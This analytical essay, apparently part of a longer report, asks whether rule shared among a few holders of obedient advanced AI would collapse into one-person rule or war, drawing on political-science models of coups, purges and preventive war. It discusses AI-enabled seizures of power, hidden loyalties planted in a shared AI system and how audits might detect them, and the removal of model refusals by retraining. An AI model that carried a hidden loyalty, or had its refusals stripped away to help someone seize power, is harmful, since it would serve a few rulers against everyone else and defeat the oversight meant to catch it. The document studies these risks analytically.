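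The most important restraint has been the power to remove the leader. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, citing work by Geddes, Wright and Frantz among others, notes that military and government elites, not protesters, have ousted most dictators. Mass uprisings occurred in fewer than 4 per cent of years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60 per cent of autocratic regimes never faced a major nonviolent campaign. Insiders have usually removed leaders by irregular means. Gehlbach and colleagues cite a count by Milan Svolik in which about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

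Under rule by one with obedient AI, this restraint is absent by definition. In a group that shares one AI system, it could become easier to use than ever before. If the AI obeys any majority, three of five rulers can vote to remove a dangerous chairman without needing loyal troops or risking execution. Three ambitious rulers can remove two decent ones just as easily. If each ruler has a separate system, removing one means defeating that ruler's AI forces, which is close to war.

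Obedient AI therefore removes most restraints that came from subordinates and the public, but it may preserve or even strengthen the restraints that rulers hold over one another. Whether those restraints endure or one ruler gradually gains control of them all is a separate problem.

### AI that refuses to help one faction

AI systems might replace some of the lost restraints if they refused to help anyone seize power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic observes there that people who seized power have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks it to, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The few things Claude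 should never do, whatever the instructions or arguments, include helping anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use them for persecution or mass surveillance, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic life. Under the spec, the models should also put OpenAI's top-level rules above instructions from developers and users. This protects the rules from customers who want to break them, but the promise about misuse depends on OpenAI keeping it.

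An AI that can refuse its controller's orders is not fully obedient, and somebody has to set the limits of its obedience, which are hard to write. Pinochet became president under decrees that the junta had issued, so a system that checked only whether his actions were legal might have helped him. The tests in Anthropic's constitution are instead whether people gain power by fair methods, whether elections, courts or a free press can still check that power, and whether they act openly. Those tests would have ruled out the Chilean coup. They give less guidance if three members of an unelected council try to expel a fourth, since each side will accuse the other of a power grab and neither answers to voters.

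The main objection is that whoever controls training, such as a laboratory chief who wanted help with a coup, could train a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic states that its constitution covers only its general-access models, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Armies and intelligence agencies are obvious customers for specialised models. Researchers have also used fairly little extra training to remove refusals from models whose weights are public.

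This objection is strongest against rule by one. An AI's refusal to help might slow a lone plotter, because retraining a model takes time and, for now, the help of engineers who might object. Once the plotter has won and AI does the engineering, nothing stops the plotter from training the refusal away. Among several rulers, the refusal could last longer if none of them can retrain the shared system without the others' approval. Suppose one of five rulers wants to remove the rule against helping any member seize power, and each of the other four has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, through bribery or bad judgement. The change then has an 18 per cent chance of passing if it needs a majority of the five, and less than a 1 per cent chance if it needs all of them. These figures assume that nobody can secretly alter the system, for example by planting a hidden loyalty during training.

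The same arrangement protects outsiders much less. Suppose a rule forbids the AI from driving people off their land, and all five rulers would profit from the land. If one ruler proposes dropping the rule and each of the other four has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the change passes 97 per cent of the time under majority voting and 41 per cent of the time under unanimity. To protect outsiders reliably, the AI would have to refuse even when all five rulers ordered it to drop the rule. The rulers would then no longer have final control over everything, because the people who wrote the rule would still be deciding part of the future.

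## How shared rule turns into one-person rule

Colleagues can restrain a ruler only while they can still remove him, and a ruler can escape this restraint by gradually weakening them. Stalin came to rule alone even though the Soviet Politburo kept its formal rules. If a group of rulers with advanced AI went the same way, any benefits of sharing power would be temporary.

### Small grabs that go unpunished

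Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a dictator and a ruling coalition, meaning the insiders whose support he needs. The dictator can use his position to take power from them, and they can threaten a coup to deter him. The argument, which Svolik (2012) extended in a book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, goes in steps:

1. The dictator decides whether to take a little more power, for example by giving a loyal officer command of the troops in the capital.
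2. His allies see only imperfect signs of what he is doing. The officer might be part of a power grab, or might just have been the best candidate.
3. The allies decide whether to rebel. If they win, somebody else leads. If they lose, they can expect prison or worse.
4. If the dictator did grab power and nobody rebelled, he starts the next round stronger, and a rebellion is less likely to succeed than before.

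A hypothetical example shows why the allies may never act. Suppose shared rule is worth 100 to them, life under a leader they can no longer control is worth 50, and a failed rebellion leaves them with 0. If a rebellion has an 80 per cent chance of restoring shared rule, they should rebel once they are more than 40 per cent sure that the leader is grabbing power. If one successful grab cuts that chance to 65 per cent, they need to be more than 70 per cent sure. If another cuts it to 50 per cent, they gain nothing by rebelling even when they are certain.

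Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader, and established once they can't. Moving from one to the other is risky for the leader. For example, a leader who needs three successful power grabs, with a 60, 75 and 90 per cent chance of success, becomes established only about 40 per cent of the time. But if the allies replace each fallen leader with another who tries the same thing, the chance that at least one of five leaders succeeds is over 90 per cent.

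Dictators' allies do carry out their threats to remove them. In Svolik's data on dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War, coups by insiders removed 205 of 303 (68 per cent). Popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures can't show how often the threat fails, because they leave out leaders who stayed in power until they died of natural causes.

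A leader can improve his odds by timing a purge well. Purging strong allies may provoke an immediate coup, but leaves fewer people able to launch one later. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, therefore predicts that dictators purge when their rivals are temporarily weak.

A leader may also make himself safer by enlarging the ruling group, because new members dilute the opposition. Timoneda, in *Institutions as Signals*, imagines a coalition of ten in which five are secretly plotting and one more defector would be enough to bring down the dictator. If the dictator brings in two newcomers, the plotters need seven of the twelve members, and they have to sound out strangers who might report them.

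Larger groups have another weakness, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Every ally benefits if somebody confronts the leader, but whoever does it takes the risk. Suppose a single objector can stop a grab, and objecting harms an ally half as much as the grab would. A lone ally always objects. If several allies follow the same strategy and each decides without knowing what the others will do, the chance that nobody objects is 25 per cent with two allies, 40 per cent with four and 48 per cent with nineteen. Allies who can talk in private may avoid the problem by agreeing to object together, so a leader has a good reason to spy on them.

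### Why a council needs a credible rebellion

A dictator and his allies might write down rules for sharing power, but no court or police force above them can enforce those rules. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that councils, parties and legislatures make such a deal last longer, but only while the allies could still rebel.

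Their explanation is about secrecy. Suppose the leader says that revenue has collapsed and that he can't pay his allies this year. If they can't check, they have to threaten rebellion even when he is telling the truth, because otherwise he will lie every year. Some rebellions will then topple honest leaders. A council that inspects the accounts prevents these mistakes. The leader can then expect to stay in office longer if he doesn't cheat, so he has more to lose by cheating.

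To illustrate with numbers that are not Boix and Svolik's, suppose that 60 per cent of years are good, that the leader owes his allies 40 per cent of the proceeds in a good year, and that a rebellion would succeed half the time. By their formulas, a leader keeps the bargain if he values next year at least 69 per cent as much as this year when there is a council, or at least 80 per cent as much when there is none. If rebellions would succeed only one time in ten, the thresholds rise to 92 per cent with a council and 95 per cent without one. A leader who values next year at 75 per cent of this one would share power only if he faced both a council and allies strong enough to have an even chance of rebelling successfully.

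The model also shows how quickly a rebellion becomes hopeless. Let *λ* be the leader's own share of all the power in the country and *κ* the share that anybody needs in order to govern. The leader recruits just enough allies to make up the difference. To replace him, the fraction of those allies who must defect is

(2*κ* − 1) / (*κ* − *λ*)

Suppose it takes 60 per cent of the power to govern, and a leader and his allies together hold exactly that much. If the leader has 10 per cent, 40 per cent of his allies must defect for a rebellion to succeed. If he has 30 per cent, two-thirds of them must defect, and if he has 40 per cent, all of them must. Above 40 per cent, no rebellion can succeed even if everybody joins it, although the leader still can't govern alone until he reaches 60 per cent.

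Boix and Svolik find some statistical support for the theory. They use two rough indicators of a shift in the balance of power, the end of the Cold War and how much a country depends on a few exports. Both were related, in the way the theory predicts, to whether dictatorships had legislatures. But a legislature is very different from a council of five, and either indicator could affect legislatures for other reasons.

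A leader may also have his own reasons to leave his allies strong. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) argues that a dictator benefits from credible power-sharing because it makes conspiracies, coups and rebellions less likely. Insiders who feel safe have less reason to plot. The leader's motive to share power weakens when he has a guard that nobody can bribe or recruit.

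### Why five rulers might become three

Several members of a group can also gang up on the rest. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), later published as "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies", models a group in which any members who together hold most of the power can expel the others. The survivors divide everything in proportion to their power, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel more people later. Each member therefore has to work out whether they would survive the next purge before joining this one.

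Suppose the members have nearly equal power, with small differences that prevent ties. A single ruler is stable, but a group of two is not, because the slightly stronger member holds a majority of the power and can expel the other. A group of three is stable. Any two members could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be expelled, so that person refuses to take part.

If five rulers hold 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 per cent of the power, any three of them have a majority. A group of three is stable, but a group of four is not, because three of its members would expel the fourth. In this model the three weakest rulers expel the two strongest, so being the most powerful of five near-equals can get a ruler expelled. The three weakest join together because each gets a larger share with weaker partners. The ruler with 18 per cent, for example, would get 32 per cent of everything in a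 group with the other two weak members, but only 30 per cent in a group with the two strongest.

The same reasoning gives stable sizes of 1, 3, 7 and 15, each twice the previous size plus one. Seven rulers are stable because three of them are not a majority, and any group of four, five or six would then expel more members. A group of ten should shrink to seven, and a group of twenty to fifteen. This assumes that votes never tie. If all rulers had exactly equal power, neither of two rulers could outvote the other, and the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4 and 8. Slight inequality seems more realistic, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

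Making expulsion harder does not always protect members. Suppose a group of three is stable under majority rule. If expulsion instead took 60 per cent of the group's power, two members could safely remove the third, because neither could then remove the other. Only a unanimity rule, which lets members veto their own expulsion, protects everyone, and that rule also needs someone to enforce it.

The model assumes that purges are free and always work, and that rulers care only about how much power they end up with. Without those assumptions, whether a ruler should attempt a purge depends heavily on what he wants. A ruler with linear values who could go from a fifth of the world to a third should accept up to a 40 per cent risk that the purge fails and leaves him with nothing. In the earlier example of a ruler with satiable values, a tenth of the world was worth 99 out of 100, so the same purge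 offers him less than one extra point, and a 1 per cent risk of losing everything is enough to deter him. Five easily satisfied rulers might share power for a very long time, unless they came to fear that one of them was less easily satisfied than he seemed.

### Rome, Moscow, Beijing and Mexico City

Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus began to dominate Roman politics together around 60 BC. Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. That fits the model, in which three rulers can be stable where two are not, but it also shows that a trio is fragile if nobody replaces a member who dies. The second triumvirate fits less well. Octavian forced out Lepidus in 36 BC, when Lepidus's soldiers deserted him, and Mark Antony did nothing to stop it. Octavian defeated Antony at Actium five years later and then ruled alone.

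The Soviet Union moved from shared rule to one-person rule, and later back toward shared rule. Boix and Svolik describe a Politburo that broadly followed its own rules from 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, by which time Stalin was too strong for his allies to remove. After that, he made the main decisions with four to eight people he chose, at informal meetings that were often held late at night and left no record. He had to give his associates more independence during the Second World War, and as soon as it ended he attacked them to regain the power he had given up. Yet in the early 1950s, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, the others met about 40 times a year without him and set up committees with fixed members and agendas.

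Those habits became the basis of collective leadership after Stalin died in 1953. In 1957, several of Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues suspected he was about to get rid of them and tried to remove him, but failed. His colleagues removed him in 1964. The rules on paper had hardly changed since Stalin's time, so they alone can't explain why Stalin was safe and Khrushchev wasn't. Boix and Svolik think the difference was the balance of power, and the revival of committee work whenever Stalin was weaker supports their view.

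China's leaders shared power for over three decades after Mao's death, then largely stopped. PRI (2022), an American public radio organisation, reports on research by Leber and colleagues into how an "old guard" of senior figures could constrain a leader. These figures had long experience and networks of people who owed them favours, but they also had to trust one another enough to act together. The publisher's description of Svolik's November 2012 book gives contemporary China as an example of regular and institutionalised changes of leader.

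Xi Jinping became head of the party that same month. His campaign against corruption brought down powerful figures, including Zhou Yongkang, the former head of domestic security. Each case could be read as an honest prosecution, and many of the accused probably were corrupt. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Everybody could see this change, but by then few people were in a position to object. In 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader, with a top committee made up mostly of his allies.

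Shared rule lasted in Mexico under a single party. The country had over 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, and strongmen continued to take power by force into the twentieth century. In 1929, its political bosses founded a party, later called the Institutional Revolutionary Party, that settled their disputes peacefully. It governed until 2000, and every president from 1934 onwards left after a single six-year term. Ambitious politicians could expect another chance soon, and a president who tried to stay on would have broken a clear rule. Unlike a group of five rulers with robot armies, the party also contained thousands of people with local power of their own.

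### What AI changes

Military force usually decides whether a leader can be removed, so it matters who commands the AI that replaces soldiers. According to figures cited by Gehlbach and colleagues, the military was involved in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. If AI security forces are commanded by one office, its holder could go from 10 per cent of the power to well over 40 per cent in a single step, a gain that took Stalin years of risky steps. To prevent this, the other rulers would have to insist on splitting the command, or on several people approving each order, before these forces are deployed.

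AI would also remove a weakness of one-person rule. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on how dictatorships survive, notes that dictators often fill jobs that require competence with people chosen for their loyalty. An obedient AI would be both loyal and competent, so a leader would no longer have to accept bad government to stay safe.

One ruler may come to dominate the others without seizing power if his AI improves faster than theirs. Suppose three rulers start equal, but one ruler's strength doubles every four months and the others' every five. After 20 months, the first is as strong as the other two combined. With five rulers, it takes 40 months for one to match the other four. Nobody has broken a rule or given the others a clear moment to object. Sharing breakthroughs or cutting off the leader's supply of chips could stop this,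 but the others would have to act while they were still stronger combined than he was.

Hidden loyalties, which the coup report discussed as a way to seize a state, would also work against fellow rulers. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular ruler has planted one in the group's shared AI, and an audit detects 90 per cent of hidden loyalties but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean systems. If the audit flags the system, the chance that he is guilty is only about 15 per cent. In the earlier example, allies with an 80 per cent chance of winning needed to be more than 40 per cent sure before they rebelled, so they would not rebel on the flag alone. They might also be wrong about their chance of winning, because the AI they rely on could change sides.

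Better monitoring would help a great deal. If the audit caught 99.9 per cent of hidden loyalties and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of clean systems, a flagged system would have a 91 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty. AI could also watch appointments, budgets and orders to weapons continuously, and report each small grab for power to every ruler on the day it happened. The allies could then threaten to reverse a single appointment, which is more believable than threatening a coup because it is much less dangerous.

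But the allies in the example gain nothing by rebelling when their chance of success is 50 per cent, even if they are certain of the leader's guilt. Monitoring therefore has to start while they are still strong. It also has to report to all of them equally. A leader who controlled the monitoring system could use it to find out which allies were talking to one another, and they would lose the privacy they need to organise against him.

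AI seems more likely to speed up the shift from shared rule to one-person rule than to stop it, unless the rulers divide control of force and monitoring at the start. By default, AI removes the obstacles that slowed past leaders, while shared monitoring and joint command have to be built. Rulers with separate, well-matched AI systems are better placed to keep sharing power, since each keeps a force that the others can't simply switch off. This could change if AI could enforce the rulers' original bargain, because Boix and Svolik's argument assumes that no authority exists above the rulers.

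### A small risk every year

Shared rule that lasts 70 years looks very stable by historical standards, but 70 years is a short time if the rulers are deciding what happens over thousands of years. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for a millennium.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
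|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

No dictatorship offers evidence about risks as low as those in the last two rows. Someone who watched one council survive for 70 years couldn't tell whether its yearly risk was 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

The yearly risk might not stay constant. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every decade because the rulers kept improving their safeguards, shared rule would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting forever. The risk could also rise, for example each time a new generation of AI gave one ruler a temporary lead.

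Shared rule doesn't always collapse into one-person rule. Chile's junta and Mexico's ruling party both gave way to elections. But in both countries, voters and officials willing to accept the results still had some power, which they might not have if the rulers had obedient AI. The opposite change, from one ruler back to several, has often depended on the ruler's death, as it did in the Soviet Union when Stalin died in 1953. A ruler who could use advanced medicine to live for centuries, or leave command to an AI that kept following his wishes, would prevent that. Shared rule could then collapse into one-person rule in any year, and the change might be permanent.

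The risk of collapse matters more the longer the rulers wait to make irreversible decisions. If they permanently divide the galaxies within their first ten years, and each can defend their share, an arrangement with a 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting long enough. If they take a thousand years to think the decision over, at the same risk, the group that agreed to wait will almost certainly not be the one that makes it.

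## War between rival holders of advanced AI

Shared rule can also end in open war, if one ruler tries to take by force what the others hold. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rulers who could foresee the result would do better to divide the world accordingly without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops sensible leaders from reaching such a deal. He considers the usual answer incomplete. The lack of a higher authority to punish attackers explains why a leader is free to fight, but not why fighting would be better than every available bargain.

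### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose rulers A and B disagree about how to divide the world. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would cost A and B the amounts *a* and *b*, measured as fractions of what is at stake. A can then expect *p* − *a* from a war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

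With *p* = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, this bargaining range runs from 40 to 60 per cent. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would run from 70 to 90 per cent. B would get much less but would still have no reason to fight.

The width of the range of divisions that both rulers prefer to war depends on what they value, because their losses from war are measured relative to the stakes. A ruler who cares only about 20 billion galaxies might see a war that killed a billion people as almost no loss. If each ruler's loss were 0.001 of the stakes, the range would shrink to between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, and a small misjudgement could put a proposal outside it. In the earlier example of satiable values, 1 per cent of the world was worth 95 out of 100, while an even chance of winning everything is worth 50 at most. Two rulers with such values would both prefer peace under any division that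 gave each of them at least 1 per cent.

The range also depends on neither ruler liking risk for its own sake. Fearon compares a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler, and suggests that Hitler may have been such a leader.

### Hidden strength and false confidence

A deal can fail because the rulers disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at *p*, B puts its chance at *r*, and fighting would lose them *a* and *b* respectively, as shares of what they are dividing. No division satisfies both when *p* + *r* is greater than 1 + *a* + *b*. If each would lose 0.1, they can't agree when each believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning.

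Two perfectly rational rulers with the same information should make the same estimate of who would win a war, so any disagreement between them has to come from something only one of them knows. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once, and he had much better intelligence about both armies than the Russians did. Japan could hardly share what it knew, because the Russians would have dismissed its claims as boasting, and a detailed explanation of its plan would have helped them defeat it.

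Advanced AI would make some kinds of military strength easier to judge. A ruler's AI could count an enemy's drones in satellite pictures and simulate the war thousands of times. But software is easier to hide than battleships, and a ruler who proves they can break into an enemy's control systems shows the enemy what to repair. A ruler whose AI flatters them may also overrate their own forces.

Rulers can also hide how much a war would hurt them. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and fighting would do A harm worth 10 per cent of what is in dispute. A knows only that the harm to B would be between 0 and 20 per cent, with every value equally likely. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it does best in Fearon's model by demanding 55 per cent, which B rejects a quarter of the time. A runs this risk because, on average, the larger share it gets if B accepts slightly outweighs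 what it loses if B fights. Letting B describe the harm first doesn't help, since B would always claim that war would barely hurt it. If A could narrow the range to between 0 and 10 per cent, it would demand only half and there would be no war, so better spying can keep the peace even when it leaves some doubt.

Honest AI advisers might help even more by correcting leaders' mistakes in reasoning. Fearon suspects that faulty reasoning explains more disagreements about strength than secrecy does. If secrecy explained most of them, leaders would take an enemy's firmness in a crisis as a sign that the enemy was stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knows of no clear case in which they did.

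### When one ruler is about to pull ahead

A commitment problem can cause a war even between rulers who know everything about each other. Suppose ruler A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now but will have a 95 per cent chance from next year onwards, because its AI is improving faster. The two rulers divide each year's output between them. Each values any year's output at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so owning everything forever is worth ten years' output. Each would lose one year's output in a war, or a tenth of that total.

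If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. Both sides would do better with a permanent equal split, which would be worth 5 to each. But next year a war would be worth only −0.5 to B (0.05 × 10 − 1), so A could demand everything and B would give in. Until then, the most A can offer is all of this year's output, which is worth 1. B attacks because that is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now.

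Even if B is quite sure that A will never attack, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger. A may sincerely want to keep its promise today, but B also has to consider what A will want later.

Making war more damaging has surprisingly little effect at first. When the damage to B equals a tenth of the total, B tolerates a rise in A's chances to about 57 per cent. At three-tenths, B tolerates a rise to 59 per cent, because a more damaging war also lets A demand more later. Once the damage reaches four-tenths, B gives in however strong A will become. A nuclear war could easily be that damaging for a ruler who cares about people and cities.

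Whether B fights depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If A's chance of winning rose evenly from 50 to 95 per cent over eight years, B would not fight in this model. A could keep the peace by giving B about nine-tenths of the first year's output and a little less each year after that. B would still end up with nothing, so shared rule would become one-person rule without a war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds more generally that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

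Very long lives would make preventive war more tempting. If each ruler valued next year at 99 per cent of this one, and war still destroyed a tenth of the total, B would fight to prevent a permanent rise of one percentage point in A's chances of winning. One year's output would be too little to compensate B for centuries of subordination, so A would have to offer something that lasts, such as territory that B could defend even after A had pulled ahead.

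### Why AI could shift power so quickly

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else. They expect this developer's lead to keep growing once AI improves AI, and the developer to then use its AI to design weapons and run the factories that make them.

A rival could fall hopelessly behind in strength even if its lag in months never grew. The table shows how much a constant seven-month lag, the average for Chinese models behind American ones, would matter at different rates of progress. It assumes that each ruler's strength doubles at regular intervals and that a ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the combined strength.

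| Strength doubles every | Leader's strength compared with rival's | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 7 months | 2 times | 67% |
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 77% |
| 2 months | 11 times | 92% |
| 1 month | 128 times | 99% |

If research automation cut the doubling time from twelve months to one, the rival's chances would fall from respectable to almost none. A rival who saw this coming would have a strong reason to act early. But better AI takes time to become military strength, because its holder still has to test weapons and build them in large numbers. Amadori and colleagues also describe experts who expect AI to replace much human work without ever giving one country the means to defeat all the others. If these experts are right, the shift may be slow enough for rivals to renegotiate as power changes.

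In 1914, fear of Russia's growing military power made German leaders more willing to risk a general war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon doubts that fear of a rising rival is usually enough on its own to cause war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

The rising ruler can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its advantage. European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and an AI leader could likewise share its model or its chips. However, a ruler asked to hand over a source of power may fear that more demands will follow. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it thought he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a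 war that both had wanted to avoid. If AI could make promises verifiable and binding, rulers might need fewer such transfers.

### First strikes, speed and distance

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability *p*₁ if it attacks first and *p*₂ if B does. A stable deal must then give A a share of the disputed prize between *p*₁ − *a* and *p*₂ + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the losses A and B would suffer from war, as fractions of the prize.

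If each side would lose 10 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, then with an attacker's advantage of 55 to 45, neither would attack as long as A's share was between 45 and 55 per cent. With an advantage of 65 to 35, no division would prevent an attack, because A would attack if it had less than 55 per cent and B would attack if A had more than 45. Both would still prefer an equal split to war, but neither could trust the other to respect it.

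Amadori and colleagues list several technologies that might favour the attacker, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation and huge coordinated swarms of drones. Missile defence could also favour the attacker. If robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, a ruler might attack first and shoot down whatever missiles survived. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software before anyone exploited them. Nobody knows which side would benefit more, and the answer could differ between computer networks, biology and conventional war.

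Rulers can reduce the value of a first strike by making their forces harder to destroy. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. AI rulers could keep copies of their systems in hidden bunkers or in orbit, along with enough weapons to retaliate. Those precautions might alarm rivals who couldn't tell them from preparations to attack.

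An advantage for the attacker doesn't always make war more likely. Fearon points out that if new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely than stalemate, leaders who care mainly about survival may become more cautious.

Rapid progress would also leave rulers less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a much riskier choice. Rulers might let AI systems respond to attacks automatically, and a false alarm could then start a war before anyone could check it. The same systems could also negotiate far faster than diplomats if the rulers had authorised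 them to make concessions.

In space, distance would give some warning, though perhaps not much. A weapon launched from the nearest star system at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about six months after the light from its launch. At 99 per cent, the defender would have about 16 days. Such a weapon might wreck a planet, but a ruler spread across thousands of star systems could survive and retaliate. Capturing a distant system intact would also be much harder than destroying it, and a ruler who wants resources gains little by destroying them.

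If settlers in space can defend whatever they reach, a division of the galaxies could last without anyone to enforce it. The danger of war would then come earlier, because the first ruler to launch might claim territory that nobody could ever take from them. The others would have a reason to attack the launch sites while everyone was still close to Earth.

### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

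Fearon thinks leaders can usually find a compromise even in disputes that seem to allow none, such as which of two princes should become king. He suggests they could pay the loser, link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. Galaxies and computing capacity are easy to divide, so the prize most likely to be indivisible is control of a single AI system that governs everything.

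Even if the stakes cannot be divided, two rulers with equal chances of winning a war would do better to toss a coin, since each would have the same chance of victory without the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell therefore argues that apparently indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. Joint control of the AI would avoid the need for a coin toss, but only if neither ruler could later shut the other out.

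### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to discourage any state from trying to dominate the rest, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on model training, and could go as far as bombing data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid. The paper also recommends that rivals make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

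If this threat worked, it would favour rule by a few over rule by one, because it would stop a leader from pulling away. The threat relies on the weaker side's fear of falling behind, the same fear that leads to war in the preventive case.

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better algorithm, and a rival might mistake ordinary commercial research for a bid for power. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after a visible attack, this kind requires attacking a project that has not yet harmed anybody. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. If each attempt had an 80 per cent chance of delaying it by a year, rivals would have only about a one in three chance of holding it back for five years. The owner of a bombed data centre might also retaliate.

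Having more rulers strengthens this deterrent by making a secret project more likely to be noticed. If each of four rivals had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing the project, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would notice. But having more rulers can also weaken the deterrent, because each would prefer somebody else to carry out the sabotage and face the retaliation.

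Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a race for superintelligence invites attack, but recommend an agreement not to race. They address people who think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they say, nuclear-armed rivals will see the project as a threat to their existence and may risk a limited strike on data centres or chip factories to stop it. A state could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman think the first two are unlikely, and the third means that the race is close and the state might lose it.

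Katzke and Futerman describe the race to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 6, racing together is worth 3, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Each side should then hold back if it is more than 43 per cent sure that the other will. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level. Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems doubtful when private companies are building the most advanced systems for ordinary customers.

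The example depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why it would be: the race might start a war, the state might lose control of the AI, and the AI's controllers might end democracy at home. If AI is obedient, the second reason doesn't apply. The third would not deter someone who wants to be one of those controllers, which leaves only the risk of war. Such a person might therefore value racing alone at more than 10, and would then race whatever the others did.

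### Whether near-equal rivals can coexist

Some who expect a secure lone ruler to behave well also think that near-equal holders of advanced AI could not coexist for long. They argue that an AI that improves itself and designs weapons can quickly invent new forms of power, which no past form of power could do. Any of the rulers could therefore tell their AI to work in secret, perhaps underground or in space, until it found a way to win. If the first attack succeeded, the victims would have no later chance to punish it. This gives the most ruthless ruler an advantage, and the others, knowing this, may decide to strike first.

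People who make this argument think the danger of war among a handful of rulers would build up over time, and that new technology could upset the balance at any moment. They don't necessarily expect an immediate war, since the nine states with nuclear weapons have avoided a nuclear war with one another. They also expect whoever is ahead to sabotage the others before several rulers become nearly equal. They see the United States and China as the most likely exception because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

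One objection is that the argument makes inconsistent assumptions about how easy a first attack would be. If a first attack could be decisive, the leading project could stop its competitors early, and there would never be several near-equals. If the leader couldn't stop them, a later attack might not be decisive either. However, an attack could be possible without being easy, so a ruler who avoided a bloody and uncertain attack early on might later become frightened enough to launch one.

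An attacker would also have to consider the rulers who stayed out of the war. Suppose five rulers have 20 units of strength each, and a war between two of them destroys a quarter of their combined strength. The winner ends up with 30 units, and the three bystanders have 60 between them. Together they could defeat the winner, so the war may not be worth starting. This protection doesn't exist when there are only two rulers, and it fails if one ruler can disable all four rivals at once or if the bystanders don't trust one another enough to unite.

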